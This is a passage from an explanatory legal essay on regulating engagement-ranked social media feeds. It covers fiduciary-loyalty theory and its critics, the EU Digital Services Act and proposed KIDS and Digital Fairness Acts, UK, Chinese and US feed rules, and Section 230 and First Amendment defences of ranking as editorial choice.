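| More weight on watching for people who keep trying to leave, with no provable injury | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The same extra weight for everyone, which happens to hold those people longest | Allowed | Disputed |
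| Diet videos for users with eating disorders, after the company's own research has linked them to relapse | Probably forbidden if a safer ranking was affordable | Forbidden |

The third choice is the most realistic, since no employee has to go looking for people who cannot stop. Balkin's definition of manipulation seems to require someone to prey on a weakness, and a company could reply that nobody did. The model statute focuses on a practice's results, so ignorance would be a much weaker excuse. A loyalty law that required proof of intent would fail to cover most of what ranking does and give companies a reason not to study their users.

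Existing consumer law does not clearly cover the second choice either. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer regulator, can act against deception, but the company has not lied to anyone. The FTC can also act against unfair practices that cause substantial injury. Richards and Hartzog think the harms of engagement meet that test, but they expect companies to argue that the benefits of a free service outweigh those harms.

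The law would still limit who could sue. Federal courts hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete injury, and Richards and colleagues acknowledge that recent Supreme Court decisions have made this harder to show in privacy cases. A user who has lost only time might have to sue in a state court or leave the matter to a regulator. Section 230 is another obstacle, because if ranking by predicted engagement counts as publishing, as Judge Gonzalez Rogers held, a state could not easily avoid the statute by calling its rule a duty of loyalty. Congress could remove this obstacle by amending Section 230.

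### Why exploiting a weakness may be wrong without injury

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a transaction can be exploitative even when both parties consent to it and both benefit. In a 1903 English case, a tug's master offered the captain of a ship in danger of colliding with another "£1,000 or no rope". The captain knowingly agreed, and paying £1,000 was better than losing the ship. The judge still refused to enforce the bargain and awarded the tug £200.

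The moral case for loyalty applies the same reasoning to the feed. The company knows that a user has trouble stopping, and it makes money by using that knowledge to keep her watching. She does choose to watch the next video, but her choice cannot excuse the company, because the company is exploiting her difficulty in choosing otherwise. In one respect, her consent counts for less than the captain's. He was desperate but could think clearly about what the rope was worth to him, whereas she has already decided to go to bed and is failing to do so.

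Balkin adds reasons to doubt that users have accepted a fair exchange. Each party to a fair bargain needs some idea of what the other is doing, but users cannot see what the company does. They also cannot judge what they are giving up, because trivial data, such as typing speed, can become revealing once a company combines it with other data.

The company in the example has evidence that this person wants to stop, and it uses that evidence against her. Much of commerce depends on weakness, but not in this way. A supermarket puts chocolate by the till, but it does not know which customers are trying to give up chocolate, and it does not move the display into their path as they leave. The company's conduct would not become acceptable if it told her what it was doing. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, but Richards and Hartzog argue that open attempts to increase engagement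 can also be wrongful.

The argument for loyalty depends on whether the user was left worse off, which the company may not know. If she stays up late on the platform and says the next morning that she loved every minute, the company has entertained her, and a rule that made her stop would be paternalistic. Balkin's definition of manipulation requires that it leave the person worse off. The argument therefore doesn't require a provable illness, but it does require some evidence of loss, such as regret or repeated attempts to leave. With that evidence, it strongly supports a ban on using a person's failure to stop to keep her on the platform. This is narrower than the claim that any business built on attention exploits its users.

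### Khan and Pozen's objections

The theory's best-known critics also want to regulate platforms, and they fear that the theory will make regulation harder. Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, set out their case in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019).

Khan and Pozen's most discussed objection is that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders. In a summary of their argument in *Symposium*, they warn that adding duties to users would leave directors with deeply divided loyalties, because what is good for users is often bad for profits.

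Balkin answered this objection in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020). Its abstract, as reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Fiduciaries* (2020), calls the model "fully consistent" with managers' duties to shareholders. He is right about the law, because directors may pursue profit only by lawful means. A carmaker's directors, for example, do not betray its shareholders by paying for compulsory airbags. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also treats a duty to users as one more legal constraint on corporate officers. Tuch defends the proposal against the same objection in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*.

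But corporate law does not answer the practical side of the objection. Khan and Pozen observe that Facebook will have little economic reason to put users first as long as advertisers are its only paying customers. A doctor who is tempted to overtreat a patient at least gets paid for curing her. In the example above, the disloyal ranking is worth $2 million a year, and the company will keep it unless it expects to lose more than that by doing so. A duty of loyalty would therefore depend on enforcement, which is hard because outsiders can rarely see a platform's ranking weights. Balkin seems to recognise this, since his 2020 proposal would also make companies open their algorithms to government inspection.

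Critics also say that loyalty is too vague to follow. An engineer could not tell from Balkin's summary, that digital fiduciaries "may not act like con artists", whether a weight of 2 on watching was too high. The model statute partly addresses this problem. It defines loyalty by the interests of reasonable users as a group, so a company need not work out what is best for each person, and its specific rules settle some cases in advance.

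For ranking, though, the central test remains vague. The essay words it in two ways, one of which requires the imbalance to be "significantly" disproportionate. A court would also have to decide what to compare. If it looked only at the change to the night-time weight, it would find that the company took all the benefit and the users bore all the loss. If it looked at the whole service, the company could point to years of free entertainment in exchange for a few dollars' worth of each user's attention. Courts make vague duties more precise by deciding cases, and "reasonable care" was no clearer to begin with, so the vagueness is more a reason to expect a slow and expensive start than to reject the duty.

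Khan and Pozen's third objection is that a duty of loyalty would make platforms look better while changing little about their business. Balkin rules out a ban on targeted advertising, though he concedes that such advertising creates "a perpetual conflict of interest" between companies and users. Balkinization (2016) explains that he and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard had also proposed a safe harbour from state regulation for companies that accept fiduciary duties. A company might take that offer if the duty was weak and the state laws were strict. Mark Zuckerberg appeared to endorse the fiduciary idea in a 2019 interview, according to Open Markets Institute's *"Information Fiduciaries" Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies*. Khan and Pozen blame many of the harms on the power of the largest platforms, and they fear "an enervating complacency" about that power.

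Balkin replies that the model will transform existing businesses and is no substitute for competition law. The second point is persuasive. A duty of loyalty doesn't prevent a government from breaking up a monopoly, and the resulting companies would not be loyal just because they were smaller. Twelve small video apps competing for the same teenagers' time might exploit them more than one large app would. The first point is only a prediction. A strictly enforced ban on profiting from compulsive use could cost platforms a lot of money, but a ban on behaving like a con artist might cost them nothing. Richards and colleagues are less open to this criticism than Balkin, because their statute would prohibit targeting advertisements based on people's activity across different companies' sites and apps.

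Khan and Pozen cite surveys in which more than two thirds of Facebook users did not know that the company collects data to classify their interests. They take this as a sign that the relationship is not truly fiduciary, since a fiduciary's clients normally understand and approve the basic terms. Balkin would take it as a reason to impose the duty. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar who developed a version of the idea before Balkin, complains on his blog TeachPrivacy that the critics took it "far too literally", when he had meant only to borrow concepts from fiduciary law. That answer is fair if a legislature writes the duty from scratch, but it would not help anyone who asked a judge to find that Facebook is already a fiduciary. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* also sees the value of Balkin's framework in legislation.

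### Loyalty bills in Congress and the states

A loyalty bill has been before Congress on and off since December 2018, when more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced the Data Care Act. Its original wording was weaker than the scholars' proposals. It would have barred a company from using identifying data to benefit itself to a user's detriment only if the use would also cause foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or would be "unexpected and highly offensive" to a reasonable user. The first condition would not cover the company with the 200,000 night-time viewers, and the company could contest the second by pointing out that every app tries to keep people watching.

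Senators reintroduced the bill in 2021, in 2023 and on 18 December 2025, according to Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3570*. The latest version would let the FTC write rules, let state attorneys general sue, and stop companies from using contracts to avoid its requirements, according to congress.wiki's *Data Care Act of 2025*. All 13 sponsors are Democrats or independents who caucus with them. The bill was still in committee on 1 September 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Data Care Act of 2025*, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

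A duty of loyalty came closest to passing Congress in 2022, at least in name. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act had support from both parties and got through committee, and its first part was entitled "Duty of Loyalty". But Richards and colleagues point out that this part contained no general duty of loyalty, only narrower rules, such as a requirement to collect no more data than a service needs. Congress never passed the bill.

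In April 2026 House Republicans released the SECURE Data Act, which takes a more conventional approach. According to Mayer Brown (2026), its requirements for companies include collecting only necessary data, getting consent for unrelated uses, and not discriminating against people who exercise their rights. Null (2026), in *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*, calls the draft a major step back from earlier federal bills. The bill would broadly override state privacy laws, according to Kerry (2026) in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, so it might prevent states from adopting their own loyalty duty. As of June the United States still had no comprehensive privacy law, according to Security Boulevard's *Hey Rocky, Watch Me Pull a Rabbit Out of My Hat!* (2026).

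Legislators in New York and Massachusetts have also considered loyalty duties, though neither state had enacted one when Richards and colleagues published their draft in 2023. States that have acted have mostly chosen other tools and focused on children. Colorado, Connecticut and Montana impose a duty of care over minors' data, according to Workforce Bulletin's *One Nation, One Privacy Law*. In September 2026 California barred social media companies from offering teenagers personalised accounts with addictive features, as Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids* reported. An inspector can check a rule like California's by opening a teenager's account, without deciding what is in anyone's best interests. Because these rules protect only minors, they would not help the 200,000 adults in the example.

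## The view that statutes should require platforms to assess and reduce risk

A lawsuit comes after an injury, and only if the injured person sues. A statutory duty applies beforehand, and a regulator enforces it.

### Why act before anyone is injured

The economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits work well when a company knows more about a risk than the government does, because the threat of damages gives the company a reason to use what it knows. But they work badly when injured people seldom sue, for instance because the harm appears slowly or is hard to trace to one company. Feeds fit both descriptions, since the company holds nearly all the data but few people could connect a relapse with a weight in a ranking formula.

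On the more hopeful assumption in the autoplay example from the discussion of the Hand formula, turning autoplay off costs the company $4 a year in advertising per teenager and prevents $10 of harm. If every teenager harmed by autoplay sued and won, the company would turn it off. If only one in ten did, the company would pay $1 per teenager in damages and keep the $4 by leaving autoplay on. More than four in ten would have to win before the company had a financial reason to change. A regulator can fine the company without waiting for any teenager to win a lawsuit.

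A duty to assess risk is also meant to put the company's knowledge to use. A platform has little reason to run a large experiment on its users' health if the results could be used as evidence against it. A statute can require the platform to investigate and report its findings to the regulator.

The quickest success so far came in 2024. In April, TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, objected that TikTok had not first assessed the risk of addiction, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days and in August made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU. This was an easy case, however, because the rewards were new and TikTok could give them up without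 changing its main feed.

### The Digital Services Act, article by article

Article 27 requires platforms, except small ones, to state in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommendations and why. They do not have to publish the weights. The company in the diet-video example could comply by writing that it considers what users watch, like and comment on, and that it treats comments as the strongest sign of interest. The woman recovering from an eating disorder would not learn from this why she keeps getting diet videos.

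Article 38 is more useful to her. It requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A chronological feed of posts from followed accounts would qualify. This feed would break the feedback loop, provided that she did not follow accounts that post about dieting, found the setting, and could keep it on. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice, because Facebook and Instagram kept returning them to the profiled feed.

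Article 28 protects minors on all but the smallest platforms. It requires "appropriate and proportionate measures" for their privacy, safety and security. This wording is about as vague as "reasonable care", so the Commission published guidelines in July 2025. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that they run to more than 60 pages and suggest making accounts private by default, designing recommender systems to reduce exposure to harmful content, and turning off by default any features that can lead to excessive use. They also advise platforms to rely more on what minors say they want to see than on their behaviour, and to let them reset their feeds. In the worked example, this would mean giving a tap on "not interested" more weight than a video watched to the end. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether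 a platform complies with Article 28.

Articles 34 and 35 contain the duty to assess and reduce risk, which applies only to the very large platforms. The process has four main steps:

1. At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on risk, the company assesses the "systemic risks" of its service. These include serious harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being.
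2. It considers how the design of its recommender system influences those risks.
3. It adopts reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them, which can include testing and changing the recommender system.
4. It pays for an independent audit and later publishes its assessment and the auditor's report.

DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* argues that both articles cover addictive design, although neither mentions it. It bases this on Recital 83, one of the Act's explanatory passages, which refers to interfaces that "may stimulate behavioural addictions".

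This duty suits a company that can predict that some of its users will relapse but cannot say which ones. In negligence, that uncertainty makes it harder for each claimant to prove causation. Under Article 34, the company has to consider its users as a group, and the Commission does not have to show that the feed made any particular person ill. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Article 54 also lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach, but they have to prove causation in a national court.

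### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that May. It issued its first finding on addictive design on 6 February 2026. The Commission concluded that TikTok's endless supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The finding also covered autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system. TikTok called the finding "categorically false and entirely meritless". ByteDance, TikTok's owner, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, so a fine of 6% of sales could come to about $11 billion.

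In April the Commission found that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of children under 13 using Instagram and Facebook. On 10 July it issued a finding on the addictive design of the same two apps (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). Two weeks later it found that TikTok had failed to keep children's accounts private from adults (Euronews, *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults*, 2026).

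The case that bears most directly on ranking came on 6 November. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns the feed's feedback loop. The Commission considers that repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, Martin (2026) reported that officials told journalists they were "addressing a business model" and that, as far as they knew, no regulator anywhere had taken such action before.

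Section 230 stopped claimants in Judge Gonzalez Rogers's court from treating almost the same feedback loop as a design defect. The Commission faces no such obstacle, and its finding covers adults. That finding comes closer than any other official action so far to the situation of the woman in the example.

All these findings are preliminary. The companies can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether they broke the law, and they can challenge a final decision in the EU's courts. As of November 2026 the Commission had not made a final decision against an engagement-based feed.

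### The proposed KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act

The Commission has also proposed two laws with more specific rules. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Both still need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

The first, the KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, would forbid social media and video platforms to design their services in ways intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, such as autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, and features that take away a benefit if users don't return regularly. It would also ban showing minors feeds based on profiling, according to LaCasse in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. Very large platforms would have to submit compliance plans and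 have new products independently audited, and the Commission would have to finish its investigations within 90 days. Children under 13 could not have accounts. Smalley (2026) reported in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that those aged 13 and 14 could have only a "mini account", supervised by a parent and limited by the platform to an hour a day.

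The KIDS Act would also shift the burden of proof to platforms, which would have to show that their services are safe by design. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission must show that an assessment was inadequate. The KIDS Act's safety rules would apply to every user unless an age check had shown that the user was over 18, so adults who declined the check would also get the safer version.

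The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November, covers consumers of all ages. Its main provision on feeds would require services to let people turn off features that the company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would encourage it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The Commission estimates that the whole package would prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, including the value of lost time.

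Two changes to definitions may matter as much as the switch. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". This makes it easier to apply ordinary consumer law to a company that unfairly keeps someone scrolling. The test of vulnerability would also extend to any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It might cover a recently bereaved person but probably not someone who was merely tired.

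Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much to users. The objection is a good one for compulsive use. An off switch would help those of the 200,000 late-night viewers in the earlier example who set it during the day, when they are thinking clearly, but it would do little for the rest. A company confident that few people would use the switch could offer it at almost no cost. Turning the features off by default would protect everyone who left the settings unchanged.

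### Children's feeds under the UK Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 is organised around types of content. Services that children are likely to use must assess and reduce the risks to children, including those from algorithms. Under the strictest duty, services must prevent children from encountering pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also protect children from a second group of content that includes bullying, hateful abuse, violent material and dangerous stunts. These duties took effect in July 2025.

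Ofcom, the communications regulator, has written codes of practice that explain how to comply. A company that follows them counts as meeting its duties, though it may choose other measures if they work. For a service with a recommender system and a significant risk of harmful content, the codes contain three main measures on feeds:

- Keep content that is likely to belong to the most harmful group out of children's feeds altogether.
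- Exclude content that is likely to belong to the second group, or rank it much lower.
- On large services, let children say that they do not want to see more of something, and act on it.

The first measure removes a candidate video before the system scores it, so the video cannot be recommended however high its predicted watch time. This protects a 15-year-old better than a negative weight on "not interested" would, because it does not depend on her pressing anything. But the codes contain much less about the ranking objective. Once the system has filtered out the harmful videos, it can still order the rest by whatever keeps her watching longest.

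The Act gives adults less protection. It requires the largest services to offer them optional tools that reduce how much content they see about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and the woman in the example would have to turn these tools on.

Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In March 2026 it gave six services, including TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, until the end of April to explain what they were doing to make feeds safer, enforce minimum ages, tackle grooming and test their products (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom reported in May that TikTok and YouTube had committed to no significant changes and maintained that their feeds were already safe for children. Meta agreed only to raise Facebook's protections for children's feeds to the level of Instagram's.

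Ofcom opened an investigation into TikTok on 16 July, looking particularly at how TikTok checks users' ages. TikTok estimates ages partly from users' behaviour, and an Ofcom director said that the regulator's guidance does not list this as an effective method, according to ChinaTechNews' *TikTok’s child safety measures* (2026). On 6 October Ofcom opened another investigation, into whether Meta had properly assessed the risks of illegal content and the risks to children, according to its *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026). By then the government had lost patience with this approach, having announced restrictions on social media for under-16s on 15 June and begun preparing a ban by July.

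### China's rules for minors and older people

China directly regulated recommendation algorithms before the EU did. Its *Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services* took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 8 forbids models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and requires companies to review their algorithms regularly. Article 17 requires companies to let users turn off personalised recommendations, and choose or delete the labels the system applies to them. The woman in the example could delete a label such as "dieting", but not an unnamed pattern that the system had learned from her behaviour.

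Article 18 deals with minors. Companies must not use recommendations to get them addicted to the internet, or show them material that might lead them to copy unsafe behaviour or form bad habits. Article 19 covers older people, whom Western laws on feeds hardly mention. Companies must consider their needs in areas such as travel, medical care and shopping, and must detect and deal with online fraud against them. If an older person lingers on a fraudulent investment, a feed can keep recommending it, and neither the British codes for children nor the American feed laws would help.

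In China, services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government and submit a self-assessment. In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, began a roughly three-month campaign requiring platforms to check their algorithms for problems including addiction and repetitive content. Fines under the Provisions themselves are at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is trivial for a large platform, so companies have more reason to fear the government's other powers.

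### The Kids Online Safety Act and the state feed laws

The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in the US Senate, would write a duty of care into federal law. A platform would have to use reasonable care in creating and using any design feature, to prevent and reduce listed harms to people under 17. Design features include endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. The listed harms include eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use, and clinically diagnosable depression and anxiety related to compulsive use. The duty would apply where a reasonable person would agree that the platform could have foreseen the harm and that the feature contributes to it.

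This duty is close to the one in negligence law, but the Federal Trade Commission would enforce it without needing an injured claimant. The bill also has specific rules that would let minors opt out of personalised recommendations and require the largest platforms to publish yearly reports based on an independent audit.

The Senate passed an earlier version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Senators reintroduced the bill in May 2025. A House version from December 2025 dropped the duty of care and would require platforms only to have reasonable policies against a shorter list of harms. As of December 2026, the Act is still a bill, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

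California and New York passed simpler laws in 2024. California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act both bar platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent, and both restrict notifications at night. SB 976 also requires parental controls, which limit an addictive feed to an hour a day by default. A federal appeals court let most of SB 976 take effect in September 2025 while the industry's free-speech challenge continued. The law's requirement that platforms determine users' ages starts on 1 January 2027. New York's attorney general proposed rules in September 2025, and that state's law takes effect 180 days after she issues the final version.

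Both states define a feed as addictive if it selects or orders posts using information about the user or her device, with exceptions for things such as searches and accounts she has chosen to follow. Nobody has to show that the feed is hard to stop using. This definition is easy to check but only roughly matches the harm. A feed that showed every teenager the same 500 most-watched videos would be legal, even though the company had chosen them for engagement. But a personalised feed that ranked videos by whether teenagers were still glad a week later that they had watched them would need a parent's consent.

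### What each law makes a company do

| Law | Whom its feed rules protect | What the company must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Everyone, with added rules for minors | Explain ranking, assess and reduce risks, offer a feed without profiling | In force |
| EU KIDS Act | Minors | Avoid features that encourage compulsive use, and show that the service is safe | Proposed |
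| EU Digital Fairness Act | All consumers | Let users switch off compulsive features | Proposed |
| UK Online Safety Act | Mainly children | Assess risks and keep harmful content out of children's feeds | In force |
| China's 2022 Provisions | Everyone, with added rules for minors and older people | Avoid causing addiction, offer an off switch, register some algorithms | In force |
| US Kids Online Safety Act | Under-17s | Take reasonable care over design features | Bill |
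| California SB 976 | Minors | Get a parent's consent for a personalised feed | Partly in force |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Minors | Get a parent's consent for a personalised feed | Passed, takes effect 180 days after final rules |

The Digital Services Act is the only law in force outside China that makes a company examine whether its ranking harms an adult with an eating disorder. Most legislators have preferred to protect children, whose vulnerability is easier to define and less controversial.

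Users' ages are still hard to establish. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act does not require platforms to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor, which protects privacy but gives companies an excuse for not knowing. Laws that demand reliable age checks remove that excuse but put privacy at risk. LaCasse quotes both the European Consumer Organisation and CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, on the privacy risks of the KIDS Act's age checks. The two rarely agree, so their shared concern deserves attention. A duty to make the feed safer for everyone would avoid the need to establish age, but it would also limit what adults can have by default.

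### Whether risk assessment becomes paperwork

Critics expect companies to treat risk assessments as a formality. A company that describes a risk precisely creates evidence against itself, and a vague description is harder to contradict.

TikTok's 2025 assessment largely supports them. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) shows that the company acknowledged that repeatedly watching similar videos can harm well-being even when each one complies with its rules. But TikTok rated this risk only as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also covers dangerous challenges and contact with other users. It rated the category "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them.

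TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, meant to avoid recommending many similar videos in a row. The assessment does not state how much repetition the models allow. TikTok supported the "Medium" rating by citing its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion deals with videos that do not break the rules, so the number of removals is not evidence that it works.

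A useful test would not be hard to run. Suppose a million users watch a diet video to the end, and TikTok turns dispersion off for a random half (the numbers here are invented). In that half, 8% receive at least 20 more diet videos among their next 200. In the other half, 3% do. Using dispersion for all million users would therefore spare 50,000 people this kind of feed, while 30,000 would still get it. The Commission could then argue with TikTok about whether 30,000 was too many. The number of removed videos could be the same in both halves, so counting removals might not reveal the difference.

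The assessment was still useful because the Commission could use it as evidence. The Commission accepted that TikTok had identified some of the risks, but objected that it had not properly analysed them or adopted adequate safeguards. An American claimant would usually have to sue and get a court order to obtain anything comparable. A company also cannot safely write whatever it likes, because a poor assessment is itself a breach.

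Delay is the more serious weakness. The Commission took two years to reach its first preliminary finding on TikTok's addictive design, and a child who joined at 13 when the case opened was 15 by then. Ofcom asked TikTok and YouTube to make their feeds safer and got almost nothing. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) argues for binding design rules, drawing on Amnesty International's research into how TikTok leads children who engage with mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. The KIDS Act would set some of those rules for minors. For adults, risk assessment remains the main tool, and it will be weak until a regulator specifies what companies have to measure.

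### Whether platforms will suppress lawful material

A company that faces a large fine for showing something harmful, and none for hiding something harmless, will hide too much. Software also can't reliably distinguish a video that promotes an eating disorder from one in which a former patient describes recovering, since both may mention the same foods and weights. A cautious filter would remove both, including the recovery video that might have helped some viewers.

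Within about a week of the children's duties in Britain's Online Safety Act taking effect, X and Reddit were restricting some posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine for users who had not proved their age, BBC Verify reported in August 2025. Ofcom's codes of practice call for companies to act on content that is only "likely" to be harmful, so mistakes like these are predictable. The Act does require companies to have regard to freedom of expression, but teenagers are unlikely to complain about posts they never see.

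In the United States, civil liberties and LGBTQ groups feared that state attorneys general would use the Kids Online Safety Act against material about sexuality or gender. In 2024, its sponsors responded by letting only the Federal Trade Commission enforce the duty of care. The current bill also forbids enforcement based on the viewpoint of users' speech and does not require platforms to stop minors from searching for content. These changes reduce the danger, but a platform could still demote anything about depression as a precaution.

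A regulator with the power to limit despairing posts in a feed can also use it to limit dissent. In China, the same rules that forbid addictive models also require companies to promote "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy". Independent courts are the main protection against this in Europe, but they have not yet reviewed a decision about how a platform ranks lawful posts.

The risk depends heavily on how legislators write the duty. It is greatest when a law lists harmful subjects, as Britain's does. The California and New York laws largely avoid it because a company can comply without judging any post, but teenagers there lose useful recommendations along with harmful ones. The risk from the Commission's case against TikTok falls between the two. The case concerns how often similar videos follow one another, so TikTok could respond by spacing them out while keeping every video available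 through search. Someone in recovery might then see fewer recovery videos in a row, which is a drawback, but a much smaller one than losing the videos.

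## The view that ranking is editorial choice and creates no special duty

Opponents of a special duty accept that platforms must keep their promises and obey the criminal law, as other businesses must, but they don't think a court or regulator should decide how a platform orders lawful posts. Both the platforms and civil liberties groups with little sympathy for them hold this view. They argue that US law already shields platforms from liability for what other people post, and that choosing the order of those posts is itself a form of speech. They add that adults are free to spend their time on whatever absorbs them, and that a platform that fears lawsuits will remove material some people depend on.

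Each argument could succeed or fail without the others. Congress could repeal the statute that shields platforms, but not the constitutional right to free speech. The argument about adults would apply even in a country with neither protection.

### Section 230 and the arranging of other people's posts

The statute, Section 230, grew out of two defamation cases. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not responsible for a newsletter it carried but did not edit. Four years later a New York court held that a rival, Prodigy, was liable as a publisher for a user's message, because Prodigy removed some offensive messages and so exercised editorial control. After that, the safest policy for a service was to remove nothing. Congress overturned the Prodigy rule in 1996 by providing that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information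 someone else has provided.

Prodigy had faced liability for selecting what its users saw. Supporters of the editorial view infer that Congress meant to protect selection, and that a feed merely selects on a larger scale.

The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted this argument in February 2025. A girl known as M.P. was present when Dylann Roof murdered her father, the pastor Clementa Pinckney, and eight other people at a Charleston church in 2015. She sued Facebook over its algorithm, which she called a defective product. She alleged that extremist posts produce the most engagement, so a feed ranked for engagement had shown Roof racist material that helped to radicalise him. Judge Barbara Keenan wrote in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025) that newspaper editors also put the stories they expect to sell the paper above the fold, and remain publishers when they do so. The court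 reasoned that such choices are still editorial when software makes them, and that M.P. could not show the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favoured one kind of content over another.

M.P. would have lost even without Section 230 because the court found that she had not adequately alleged causation. She had not alleged how much time Roof spent on Facebook or how his use of it led to the murders. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting*, but that does not mean the justices agreed with the ruling.

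Judge Allison Rushing agreed with her colleagues about the feed but dissented over a feature called "Groups You Should Join". She reasoned that advice to join a racist group is Facebook's own speech, unlike the group's posts. The majority left that question open because M.P. had not alleged that Roof saw the advice. On Rushing's reasoning, the woman recovering from an eating disorder could sue over a message urging her to join a dieting group, but not over a diet video at the top of her feed.

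### Ranking as protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts have long applied it to editors' decisions about what to publish. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from politicians they had criticised. Platforms claim the same freedom to decide what goes into a feed and in what order.

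The Supreme Court has discussed recommendation algorithms in two recent cases. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding terrorism. The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They reasoned that the algorithms were "agnostic" about content and matched any post with any user likely to view it, so matching terrorist videos with some users was not active help.

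*Taamneh* supports the view that ranking is not wrongful in itself, but it settles little about a duty of care. The justices asked whether the companies had knowingly given substantial help to a crime, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. They did not interpret Section 230, and they acknowledged that a service might have a duty to act in some situations. They also described the algorithms as agnostic about content, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that ranking is editorial, since editors consider what a story says.

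*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is more helpful to the platforms. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged laws in Florida and Texas that limited platforms' freedom to remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform that compiles a feed according to its own standards about content is producing its own expression. Texas could not make Facebook or YouTube change the mix of posts in their feeds to achieve what the state regarded as a better political balance.

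The majority expressly did not rule on feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, suggested in a separate opinion that the answer might differ for a system that simply shows users whatever it predicts they will like.

Real feeds combine both kinds of choice. In the worked example, the diet video's score of 1.85 came entirely from predictions about one woman's behaviour. A rule that removes gore, however many people would watch it, applies the company's own standards. Parts of the same feed could therefore receive different protection.

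Governments can regulate even protected speech to some extent. Courts can uphold a content-neutral rule if it serves an important aim and does not restrict much more speech than it needs to. Preventing compulsive use by children is far more likely to qualify as such an aim than correcting a platform's politics.

### Whether a feed can be both the company's speech and other people's

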